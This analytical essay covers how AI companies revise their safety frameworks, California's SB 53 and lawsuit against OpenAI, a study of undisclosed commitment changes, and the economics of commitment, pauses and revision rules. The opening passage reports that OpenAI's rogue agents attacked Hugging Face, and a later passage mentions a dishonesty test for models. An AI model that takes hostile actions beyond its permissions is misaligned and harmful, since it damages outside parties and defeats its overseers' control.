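A more serious dispute arose after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Two critics argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level that triggers a pause under OpenAI's framework, more than a month before the company first gave a model that rating. If the critics were right and development continued without adequate safeguards, the company broke its framework in July. A court would have to overrule the company's judgement of its own model to establish that.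 Stelling and colleagues also consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

In August, state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, later subpoenaed the company as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He sued on November 16.

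Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He is suing under public nuisance law and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he challenges, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

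Neither news report mentions SB 53. The older laws may be more useful to the state, because SB 53's only penalty for breaking a framework is a capped fine. If Bonta wins on the claim that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, companies could face liability for voluntary commitments too. But that claim would work best against a company that ignored a promise while leaving it on its website. A company that openly withdrew the promise would be much harder to sue for deception.

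### How much of a revision companies disclose

Since companies can change their frameworks freely, the public depends on them to explain what they changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how well they do this by comparing old and new versions line by line. Zhu's September 2026 study covers 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and tracks 710 commitments, from firm duties to things a company says it "may" do.

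Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company must disclose, or what happens as a result. The next step was to read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and ask whether that account alone would tell a reader about the change. There are three possible answers:

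- **Announced:** the account identifies the change and its direction. This includes a statement that a whole group of commitments became looser, if the change belongs to that group.
- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the commitment or its group but not which way it moved.
- **Silent:** the account does not mention it at all.

Eight of the pairs came with an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. The strict measure treats a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient measure does not:

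strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

The strict rate ranged from 48 percent for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86 percent for Microsoft's. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of any revision.

Some of the changes were important. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as its example. The next version of its framework refers only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In its original framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. The second version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned this.

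Zhu also finds that Anthropic first weakened its promise to pause in October 2024, well before the change that drew public attention. Anthropic replaced a general promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and the changelog did not mention it. Until February 2026, Anthropic kept a narrower duty to pause some training.

Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite ran to about 14,000 words, yet on the strict measure it left 58 of 86 material changes unannounced. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, although eight pairs are too few to be sure. The most reliable account was a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic publishes one for most revisions but did not for the February rewrite. In a later revision that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries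 fully announced only three.

#### The direction of the changes

Across all 12 pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting all of them as strengthening would lower the share to about 48 percent. That is too generous to the companies, because some additions are minor, but the 75 percent figure alone overstates how much the frameworks declined.

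Companies were also less open about weakening. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, and the gap appeared in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient measure, the figures were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies more often mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment without saying that it had become weaker than left the subject out entirely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since changelog writers may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

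The strict rate of silence rose from 60 percent in three revisions before SB 53 took effect to 67 percent in five revisions afterward. This suggests that the new duty to justify changes has not greatly improved disclosure. The rise does not show that the law made disclosure worse, because there were so few revisions and the two groups contain different companies.

#### How far to trust the numbers

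Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude language models helped with the first coding and did all the repeat checks. Anthropic makes Claude, and its policies are part of the study. Two of the models agreed well with the final coding on whether a change was material. On whether a company had announced the change, their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

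The lenient figure is less stable than the strict one. It was 53 percent until Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many from silent to partly announced, while the strict figure fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The results also depend on how finely documents are divided. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the rates were 49 and 20 percent. Accounts leave out a lot under all these choices, though the exact percentages vary.

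There is also no comparison with other industries, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at this. Zhu has published the documents and the coding, so others can check each judgement.

### Whether a duty to justify separates learning from retreat

Stelling and colleagues found the same problem by scoring the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and argued that without changelogs outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

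SB 53's duty to justify only partly answers this complaint. A company can give one reason for a revision that contains dozens of changes. That reason may be sound for some changes and irrelevant to the rest, as with Anthropic's October 2024 revision, which combined new views about danger with a longer testing interval that made compliance easier. Zhu therefore proposes that companies also list every material change and its direction, so that readers could check whether the stated reason supports each change.

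Even a complete list would not show that the reason a company gives is true. SB 53 does not require companies to cite new evidence that outsiders can inspect, and a sentence about "evolving threat models" might well satisfy it. The law does forbid materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so inventing a scientific reason for a commercial decision would be risky. A vague reason is less risky, especially because the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

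The duty to justify changes also achieves little if companies ignore it. xAI revised its framework on June 30, 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. Zhu counted 44 material changes, most of which weakened the framework, and found no published explanation for them. For example, the old framework limited a model's dishonest answers to less than half the time on a test called MASK, while the new one has only general criteria. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, but if the company published no justification anywhere, it appears to have missed the 30-day deadline.

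The duty to explain changes is still worth having. It produces a dated, public statement that critics can compare with later evidence, and a company that knows it must explain itself may drop a change it cannot defend. So far, the duty has made retreats easier to question, but critics still cannot easily tell whether a given change is a retreat.

### Whether companies promise less when promises are enforceable

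A law that punishes companies for breaking their own safety promises gives them a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. Google DeepMind's framework once said that the company would update its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe, through adversarial testing. A later version said that it "may" do so if it thought this necessary, which leaves much less basis for a lawsuit if it doesn't. But DeepMind made this change in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot simply be a response to the law.

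The best evidence for the claim is Anthropic's decision to keep two documents. In December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and would describe best practice, even where that went beyond the law. The company thus separated what it was willing to have enforced from what it thought a good developer should do. In February, it removed its promise to pause from the voluntary document.

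The binding compliance framework has not stopped Anthropic from changing its thresholds. The company reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in its voluntary policy on May 26, 2026, and in the compliance framework on June 8. In July it changed the automated-research threshold in both documents in the same order, again within about two weeks.

Anthropic's changelog for the compliance framework gives brief reasons for each revision. But Zhu reports that the company has removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the changelog against the old text. Anthropic had praised SB 53 because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, which is harder to ensure if the public cannot see what those commitments used to be.

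One commitment gained legal force but became vaguer. Anthropic's voluntary policy had described plans for independent security testing by "industry-renowned" experts. Anthropic removed those plans from the policy in the February rewrite, and in the compliance framework it says only that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken a stronger promise. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it made a small change, to at least every 12 months, saying it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU Code require a review only once a year.

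Other evidence goes against the claim. In Zhu's data, weakenings made up 72 percent of changes to existing commitments after SB 53 took effect, compared with 78 percent before. Meta's April 2026 revision added 57 new commitments. OpenAI, which had opposed AI safety legislation in California in 2024, asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. The request came soon after the Hugging Face attack, and a new legal duty would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so the request is weak evidence of what the company would promise alone.

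Companies seem to be careful about what they put in an enforceable document, but there is no good evidence that they now promise less overall. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies outside the compliance framework, so Anthropic could face a penalty for falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy, though not for openly changing it.

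## What it costs to be bound too long or released too early

A company can loosen its own safety framework much faster than a legislature can loosen a statute. That speed helps if the restriction was based on a mistaken view of the risk, but it also makes it easier to drop a restriction that people still need.

One error is to keep a restriction after the reason for it has proved wrong, as the United States has done with its ban on a nearly harmless orange dye in cosmetics. The other is to drop a restriction while the reason for it still holds. A developer would make this second error if it ended a pause because investors were impatient, even though the model was still as dangerous as everyone had thought.

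Even a careful decision can keep a rule too long or drop it too early, because both errors are judged by whether the danger was real. If the evidence stays the same, making a rule easier to drop reduces the first error and increases the second, but better evidence can reduce both.

### Why a binding promise has value

Giving up the freedom to decide later can be wise, even though a decision-maker usually knows more next year than this year. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people do build there, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build houses and the government pays for the levees. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, people wouldn't build houses there, and no levees would be needed.

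The government in this example makes the best decision available at the time, but people expected that decision and had already changed what they did because of it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and it arises here even though the government is neither short-sighted nor corrupt.

In simplified form, let x be what people do today, π the policy they expect tomorrow, and W the welfare of society. A government that waits until tomorrow treats x as fixed and chooses the policy at which

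∂W/∂π = 0.

A government that can bind itself today chooses the policy at which

∂W/∂π + (∂W/∂x)(dx/dπ) = 0.

The added term is the effect of the expected policy on today's behaviour, multiplied by how much that behaviour matters. If either factor is zero, there is no benefit to binding oneself.

An AI company benefits from promising to pause if recruits, legislators or rivals act on the promise. Once they have acted, the company already has that benefit, but a pause would still be expensive. Even well-meaning managers may then think it best to go ahead without pausing. People who foresee this will not rely on the promise.

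Regulators can have the same problem. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems at the last minute, and companies that expect another postponement have a reason to prepare late. If enough of them are unprepared, postponing again will look sensible.

Kydland and Prescott suggest making policy rules slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having Congress pass them two years before they take effect. A two-year delay would suit AI badly, since developers release several generations of models in that time. But their theory doesn't require a rigid rule. A commitment can specify different actions for different findings, as long as everyone can observe the findings. The theory therefore supports fixing in advance how a company will respond to evidence more than it supports fixing a compute threshold that the evidence may overturn.

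Commitment is also a matter of degree. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best long-term plan it can and has the same chance of abandoning it in each period. If that chance were 10 percent a quarter, the plan would have a 43 percent chance of lasting two years. Laws and company promises can both be rated by how likely they are to be abandoned in a given period, although nobody has good estimates for either.

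### Exits that cost something to use

A commitment can also allow an exit but attach a penalty to it. Economists have studied such escape clauses mostly in monetary policy. A government can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. But workers learn to anticipate this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets inflation without the extra jobs.

In the political economist Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, a government deals with this temptation by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can dismiss the banker, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. In normal times, this penalty protects the banker's independence. In an extreme crisis, the government would accept the penalty, so the banker gives it the policy it needs, which means the power to dismiss the banker can change policy without being used.

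Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, applies a similar idea to countries that have promised to keep their exchange rate fixed. The government leaves the fixed rate when

loss from staying − loss from leaving > cost of leaving.

To set the cost, society works out how severe a shock would have to be before it wanted the government to leave the commitment. The cost should equal what the government would gain by leaving at that point. It also has to fall on the policymaker personally, because a cost that everyone shares would not correct the policymaker's incentives. One example in the paper is a salary cut, with the money going to the government's budget.

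Suppose an AI company would lose 50 units in trust by using an escape clause. If a pointless restriction loses it 10 units a month and would last another 24 months, staying would lose it 240, so it leaves. If staying would lose it only 30, it stays. But it would also leave if a rival's progress raised the loss from staying to 100, even though its own model was as dangerous as before. A penalty for leaving therefore deters a company from leaving for weak reasons, but not for strong commercial ones.

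Expectations can also undermine an escape clause. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages, which makes the fixed rate more painful to keep and devaluation more attractive. Obstfeld finds that the same penalty for devaluing can lead either to the best outcome or to one much worse than under a rate nobody could change. Similarly, if rivals expected a developer to abandon an AI pause, they might speed up, which would make the pause harder to keep.

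Lohmann (2003) argues in *Why Do Institutions Matter* that the penalty for breaking a commitment depends on who is watching. Voters can remove a government that breaks a promise, but most cannot follow the details of monetary policy, so they can distinguish only a few kinds of situation. A small audience of specialists has less power but can recognise when an exception is justified. News readers could see that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but few could judge whether its biology tests had been inconclusive. An audience able to judge the evidence could forgive a justified revision and punish an unjustified one.

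### How much discretion a biased judge should have

Escape clauses leave the committed party to decide when to use them. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out how much choice someone should have if they know more than anyone else but are also biased. Its main example is a person who wants to save and knows they will be tempted to spend, but who may also turn out to have a good reason to spend that nobody else can verify.

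The model uses two numbers. The real need to spend now is θ, and β is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the person gives to the future once temptation sets in. If the need can only be low (θl) or high (θh), the best rule leaves the person no choice when

β ≤ θl/θh.

So discretion is worth removing when the bias is large compared with the difference between a weak reason and a strong one.

The paper also applies the model to governments that value public spending more than citizens do, and an AI developer is in a similar position. For the developer, θ is the actual strength of the case for speed, and β is the weight it gives safety relative to the weight the public gives it. Suppose the case for speed is twice as strong if the risk premise has failed. The developer should then have no discretion if it gives safety at most half the weight the public does.

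When θ can take many values, the best rule is often a simple limit, such as a minimum amount of saving. Amador and colleagues prove this for a wide class of distributions. People choose freely until their need reaches a level θp, and everyone with a greater need has to stop at the same limit. Unless the bias is strong enough to rule out any choice, that level satisfies

θp/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θp].

The left side is the need as the tempted person sees it at the limit, and the right side is the average real need of everyone at or above the limit.

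For example, the table shows how often a company should choose freely if the case for speed is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Weight the company gives to safety (β) | Where the limit starts (θp) | Share of cases with a free choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 73 percent |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 50 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | None |

The limit restricts the company in the cases where the argument for speed is strongest. Some of those arguments are right, and in those cases the limit makes the company more cautious than it should be. This is the downside of stopping the company from making a strong claim whenever it is tempted to.

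Commitment requires giving up flexibility only because outsiders cannot check the claim. If they could, a contract could specify the right action for each case. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study the case where checking is possible but costs money. They find that if audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the agent do anything up to a limit, or ask for an audit and then take whatever action the verified facts support. If audits are more expensive, it may be better to audit only the middle range of actions.

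Nobody has measured β for an AI company, so a legislator cannot use these formulas to decide where to set a limit. The formulas are still useful in practice because they show that an independent test of the risk premise can partly replace a legal restriction.

### A worked comparison of a law and a company policy

The costs of the two errors can be compared with some illustrative numbers. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a rule's risk premise is wrong, and that each month under a mistaken rule costs society 10 units. Once the evidence is in, a company revises its policy in 1 month and a legislature revises its law in 24, about as long as Colorado took to replace its AI law. The extra expected cost of using a law is

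0.3 × 10 × (24 − 1) = 69.

In return, the law makes it harder to abandon a rule that is still needed. Suppose it lowers the chance of that from 0.5 to 0.1, a fall of 0.4. The law is then worth having if 0.4 times the expected harm from wrongful abandonment exceeds 69, so that harm has to exceed

69 / 0.4 = 172.5.

This costs as much as about 17 months under a pointless restriction. A law against a catastrophe would pass easily, but one against a minor nuisance might not.

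If the legislature took only 8 months, about as long as the EU took to postpone its high-risk duties, the extra cost would fall to 21 and the break-even harm to 52.5. A quicker procedure might also make it easier to drop a good rule, but the 8-month law would still have the lower break-even harm unless its protection fell from 0.4 to about 0.12.

| Probability that the premise is wrong | Extra cost, 24 months | Break-even harm, 24 months | Extra cost, 8 months | Break-even harm, 8 months |
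|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 57.5 | 7 | 17.5 |
| 0.3 | 69 | 172.5 | 21 | 52.5 |
| 0.5 | 115 | 287.5 | 35 | 87.5 |

The law's protection is 0.4 in every row of the table, which is too favourable to the law in the bottom row. Abandoning a rule is wrongful only if the rule's premise holds, which is least likely in that row. If the law instead prevents the same share of wrongful abandonments in every row, the break-even harm for a 24-month law rises from about 45 in the top row to about 400 in the bottom row.

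The model also assumes that the legislature eventually acts. The Delaney Clause is still in force 39 years after the court ruling on cosmetic dyes. If the legislature took that long to act, the break-even harm would be about 3,500 units.

The drafters may also have underestimated the danger. If the probability of that is 0.2, and each month under a rule that is too weak causes a loss of 10 units, a 24-month law adds 46 units of expected loss, and the break-even harm rises from 172.5 to 287.5. That is probably an overestimate, because companies can take more precautions than the law requires.

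The model leaves out the benefits that a credible promise brings before anyone tests it, which were Kydland and Prescott's reason for making one. It also treats the harm from abandonment as a single known number. For a catastrophe, that number might be enormous and very uncertain, in which case the model's answer would depend mostly on a guess.

### Harm that cannot be undone

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for disasters that would end human civilisation, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. People can still lift a needless restriction later, and this difference is the main argument for accepting some unnecessary caution.

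The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) made a more general version of the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. If one choice is permanent and better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own because it keeps the other choice open.

The value of delay depends on how much people will learn in the meantime. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, and would otherwise bring benefits B each year. A year's delay gives up 0.9 × B on average. If research during that year is certain to show whether the model is dangerous, the delay is worthwhile when the loss from the catastrophe exceeds 9 × B. If research has only a 20 percent chance of settling the question, and the company then releases the model unless research has shown it to be dangerous, the loss must exceed 45 × B.

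A pause only postpones the risk if nobody learns anything and no safeguard improves during it. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would hold back safety research because that research needs the most advanced models. Her objection applies most strongly to a ban on training new models, since a pause in release would still let researchers study existing models.

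Delay can do permanent harm as well, since people die while they wait for a medicine. Bostrom takes this argument a long way in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only alternative were never to build it, people would gain expected years of life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below

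1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

The figure depends heavily on that medical assumption, and it ignores future generations, whose existence was central to the usual case for caution. It also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas most real proposals are for a delay. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.76 percent of the world's population. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Even assumptions this favourable to speed could therefore justify a short, productive pause. Bostrom often favours building superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

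### Pauses that outlast their reason

A restriction can last indefinitely even when the law allows it to be reversed. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, warned in *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* (2023) that campaigning for a general pause makes an indefinite one more likely. He divides past moratoriums into those that ended quickly, such as the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, and those that became lasting bans, such as those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests.

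His examples show that lasting bans are possible, but not how likely one is for AI. A ban that lasts may also still have a good reason behind it. Radioactive fallout is as harmful now as it was in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The voluntary moratorium on testing that began in 1958 collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed its tests, so it is also an example of release too early.

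The risk that a pause becomes permanent probably depends most on what it takes to end it. The 1974 pause could end once scientists had found adequate containment. A pause that ends only when someone proves that advanced AI is safe could last indefinitely, because such proof may never exist. The pauses that AI companies announced for themselves in 2026 were unlikely to become permanent, since each company could end its pause when it chose and had a strong commercial reason to do so.

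Another objection is that a pause moves development to less careful companies or countries, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise. This could raise total risk, depending on how much of the work moves and how much more dangerous it is in rivals' hands. If half the work that a developer gives up moves to rivals, total risk rises only if each unit of that work becomes more than twice as dangerous. If a fifth moves, each unit has to become more than five times as dangerous. Anthropic has not published an estimate of either figure.

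A worldwide pause would have to cover careless rivals to last, which would also keep most work from moving to them. The worry about work moving to rivals is therefore strongest when only one company or country pauses. The worry that a pause will become permanent is strongest when it is global and strictly enforced. A national ban could have both problems if it lasted for decades while other countries kept developing AI.

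### Who pays for each error

Developers and their investors suffer much of the loss from a needless restriction, though customers and patients may also lose. If a developer drops a necessary restriction, most of the victims may be people who never used its product. The developer can lose no more than it is worth, however many people it harms.

A company can therefore gain from a decision that leaves society worse off overall. Suppose a safeguard costs 60 units, of which the company pays 30, and prevents a 10 percent chance of a 1,000-unit loss, of which the company would bear a tenth. Society should keep the safeguard, because it prevents an average loss of 100 units for 60. But the company's share of that average loss is only 10 units, less than the 30 it pays, so it would rather drop the safeguard.

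Public officials can have the opposite incentive. An official who approves a model that causes a disaster may lose their job, but few people will blame them if refusing to approve a model delays a medicine by two years. Giving the decision to a regulator would reduce the influence of the company's bias, but the regulator might keep restrictions in place too long.

The company's interest also makes its conclusions less informative. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that this can happen without anyone lying. Suppose again that a premise has a 0.3 probability of being wrong. A company announces that the premise has failed 90 percent of the time when it has, but also 50 percent of the time when it hasn't. After such an announcement, the probability that the premise really has failed is

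(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 44 percent.

The premise is still more likely to be right than wrong. If the same announcement came from an independent assessor who wrongly rejected only 10 percent of sound premises, the probability that the premise was wrong would be about 79 percent.

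## Rules that state in advance how they may be revised

A company that says its own safety rule is mistaken may be right, but its word is weak evidence when it stands to gain from changing the rule. Drafters can reduce this problem by specifying in advance when the rule will be reviewed, who will decide and what evidence will count, because at that stage nobody knows whom the outcome will favour.

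### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so a deadlock removes the law instead of preserving it. Such a clause would have ended the outdated compute law in the earlier example, which survived only because the House, the Senate and the President disagreed about what should replace it.

Jacob Gersen, a law professor, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws are well suited to newly recognised risks. Legislators know little about such a risk at first, and a law that expires lets them act at once and decide again when they know more. But the law's supporters have to persuade the legislature again at every renewal.

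The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the tests would give Congress new evidence for that decision. But developers release many generations of models in seven years, so the expiry clause would not help if the law's trigger stopped working in the second year.

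A useful law can also expire because legislators are busy or quarrelling about something else. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection when they shared information about cyberattacks. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, as the federal government was about to shut down, although nobody had found that sharing had stopped being useful. Congress revived it temporarily that November. A draft AI bill from 2026 would renew the law until 2035, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

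An expiry date forces a vote on a rule, but it doesn't force anyone to update the premise behind it, so legislators can make the opposite mistake and renew the rule out of habit. In 2006, Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act's requirement that certain states and localities get federal approval before changing their voting rules, and it kept the decades-old formula for deciding which places were covered.

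### Reviews that produce their own evidence

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) surveyed US environmental, health and safety rules for programmes that both gathered new knowledge about a risk and revised the rules in response. Many laws call for a periodic review, but they found only a handful of programmes that did both.

One of these programmes covers air pollution. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee, and to explain any important departure from that advice. In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, which are specks of soot and other matter small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Industry disputed the evidence, so Congress paid for a large research programme. In 2006 the EPA cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre. It later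 lowered the annual limit from 15 to 12, and then to 9.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national limits on common air pollutants. Regulators can still consider costs when deciding how to meet a limit. This separation makes it easier for outsiders to tell whether a change in the limit reflects new evidence about danger.

The timetable is the weak point. The first review of the fine-particle limits took nine years instead of five, and the law has no automatic consequence for lateness, so someone usually has to sue to enforce the deadline.

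In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, writes the rules. The investigators therefore have less reason to defend an existing rule. AI regulators could divide the work the same way, but aviation investigators learn largely from crashes. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be revised before a catastrophe shows that it is inadequate.

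### Adjusting a treaty without ratification

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can change much faster than most treaties. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the technology at least every four years. The member countries can then adjust the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers:

1. A country proposes an adjustment at least six months before a meeting.
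2. The members try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The adjustment binds every member six months after official notice, including any that voted against it.

The Montreal Protocol's members have always reached consensus, so they have never had to vote. In 1987 they agreed that richer countries would halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. As the evidence of damage grew, they agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

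Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment. Two-thirds of the members can adopt one, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016 the members agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. That amendment took effect in 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022.

A treaty on AI could use the same division. Its members could adjust a compute threshold within months but would need an amendment to add a trigger based on how models behave. The fast route would therefore help when a threshold is set at the wrong level, but much less when the treaty measures the wrong thing. The protocol's main adjustments tightened its limits, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work if new evidence suggested less risk while some members still wanted strict limits.

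### Lifting conditions

A lifting condition specifies the evidence or approval that would end a restriction. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

Of the two conditions, only scientific consensus concerns the danger. Public support is a political condition, but it is reasonable to include because the public would bear the risk. Because the statement requires both, public support alone could not end the ban while scientists still had doubts. But the ban could also continue after scientists were satisfied if the public still objected, and the statement's premise about risk would then no longer be the reason for it.

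The statement doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or how many scientists would have to dissent for there to be none. That is normal for a short public appeal, but a law with the same wording could last indefinitely or end whenever an official declared the condition met. The 1974 pause in genetic engineering ended on a more practical condition, adequate containment.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would cap training at 10^24 operations and have a technical body update such limits. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower the cap, so the updates would mainly keep the ban effective rather than end it.

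### Making some changes harder than others

A rule can make tightening easier than loosening, since needless caution is easier to undo than a catastrophe. US energy efficiency law bars the Department of Energy from ever weakening an appliance standard it has issued. In 2004 a federal appeals court relied on this ban to stop the department from replacing a new standard for air conditioners with a looser one.

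A complete ban on loosening rules prevents unjustified loosening, but it also keeps agencies from correcting rules that are too strict. It may even discourage caution, since officials who can't reverse a strict standard have a reason to choose a weaker one at the start. A milder version lets an agency tighten a rule immediately for a limited time, but requires more evidence or wider agreement to loosen one.

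Advance notice is another safeguard because it gives critics time to object before a change takes effect. A country leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events led to its decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, claiming that it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993. Notice works only if someone can respond to it. Notice of a stricter rule also gives developers time to finish a risky training run before the rule begins, so loosening a rule should require longer notice than tightening one.

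The last option is approval by an outside body. American researchers who run federally funded studies on people generally need a review board's approval before they change an approved study, but they can act first to remove an immediate hazard to participants. These unequal rules are sensible. However, researchers can sometimes choose the board. In 2009 congressional investigators submitted a fake study of an invented surgical product to three boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. An AI developer that could choose who approved its revisions could also look for a lenient reviewer.

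### An agency that can update the law

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that a federal AI law needs an agency with the power to update it. California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, so its legislators can probably correct SB 53 when necessary, but Congress can take years to change a law even when most people agree it should. ARI therefore wants an agency to be able to change which models and developers the law covers, what company frameworks must contain and which incidents companies must report.

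Maldonado similarly proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition of frontier models and update it regularly. She cites Epoch AI's projection that notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from about 30 in 2027 to more than 200 by 2030. An agency could raise that compute threshold as ordinary models passed it, or replace it with a better measure.

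Critics can object that this weakens legislative control, because the threshold determines whom the law binds and elected representatives should arguably decide that. In the EU, Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act by objecting to it. The US Supreme Court ruled out a similar veto for Congress in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so Congress can overturn an agency's rule only by passing a measure that goes to the president, who will often support the agency. Treaties raise the same concern. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit declined to treat later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members as enforceable American law, partly because that would have let an international body make law for the United States.

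Congress can keep much of its control by writing the purpose and criteria into the statute and letting the agency set only the computation threshold. This division is reasonable because legislators are better placed to decide how much danger to accept than to estimate how much computation produces it.

Industry influence is a harder problem. An agency would depend on developers for much of its information, and developers have money to spend on persuasion. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Leaving the decision to Congress would therefore not avoid lobbying. But an agency's technical decisions attract less public attention than a vote in Congress, so it would need to publish its reasons and evidence.

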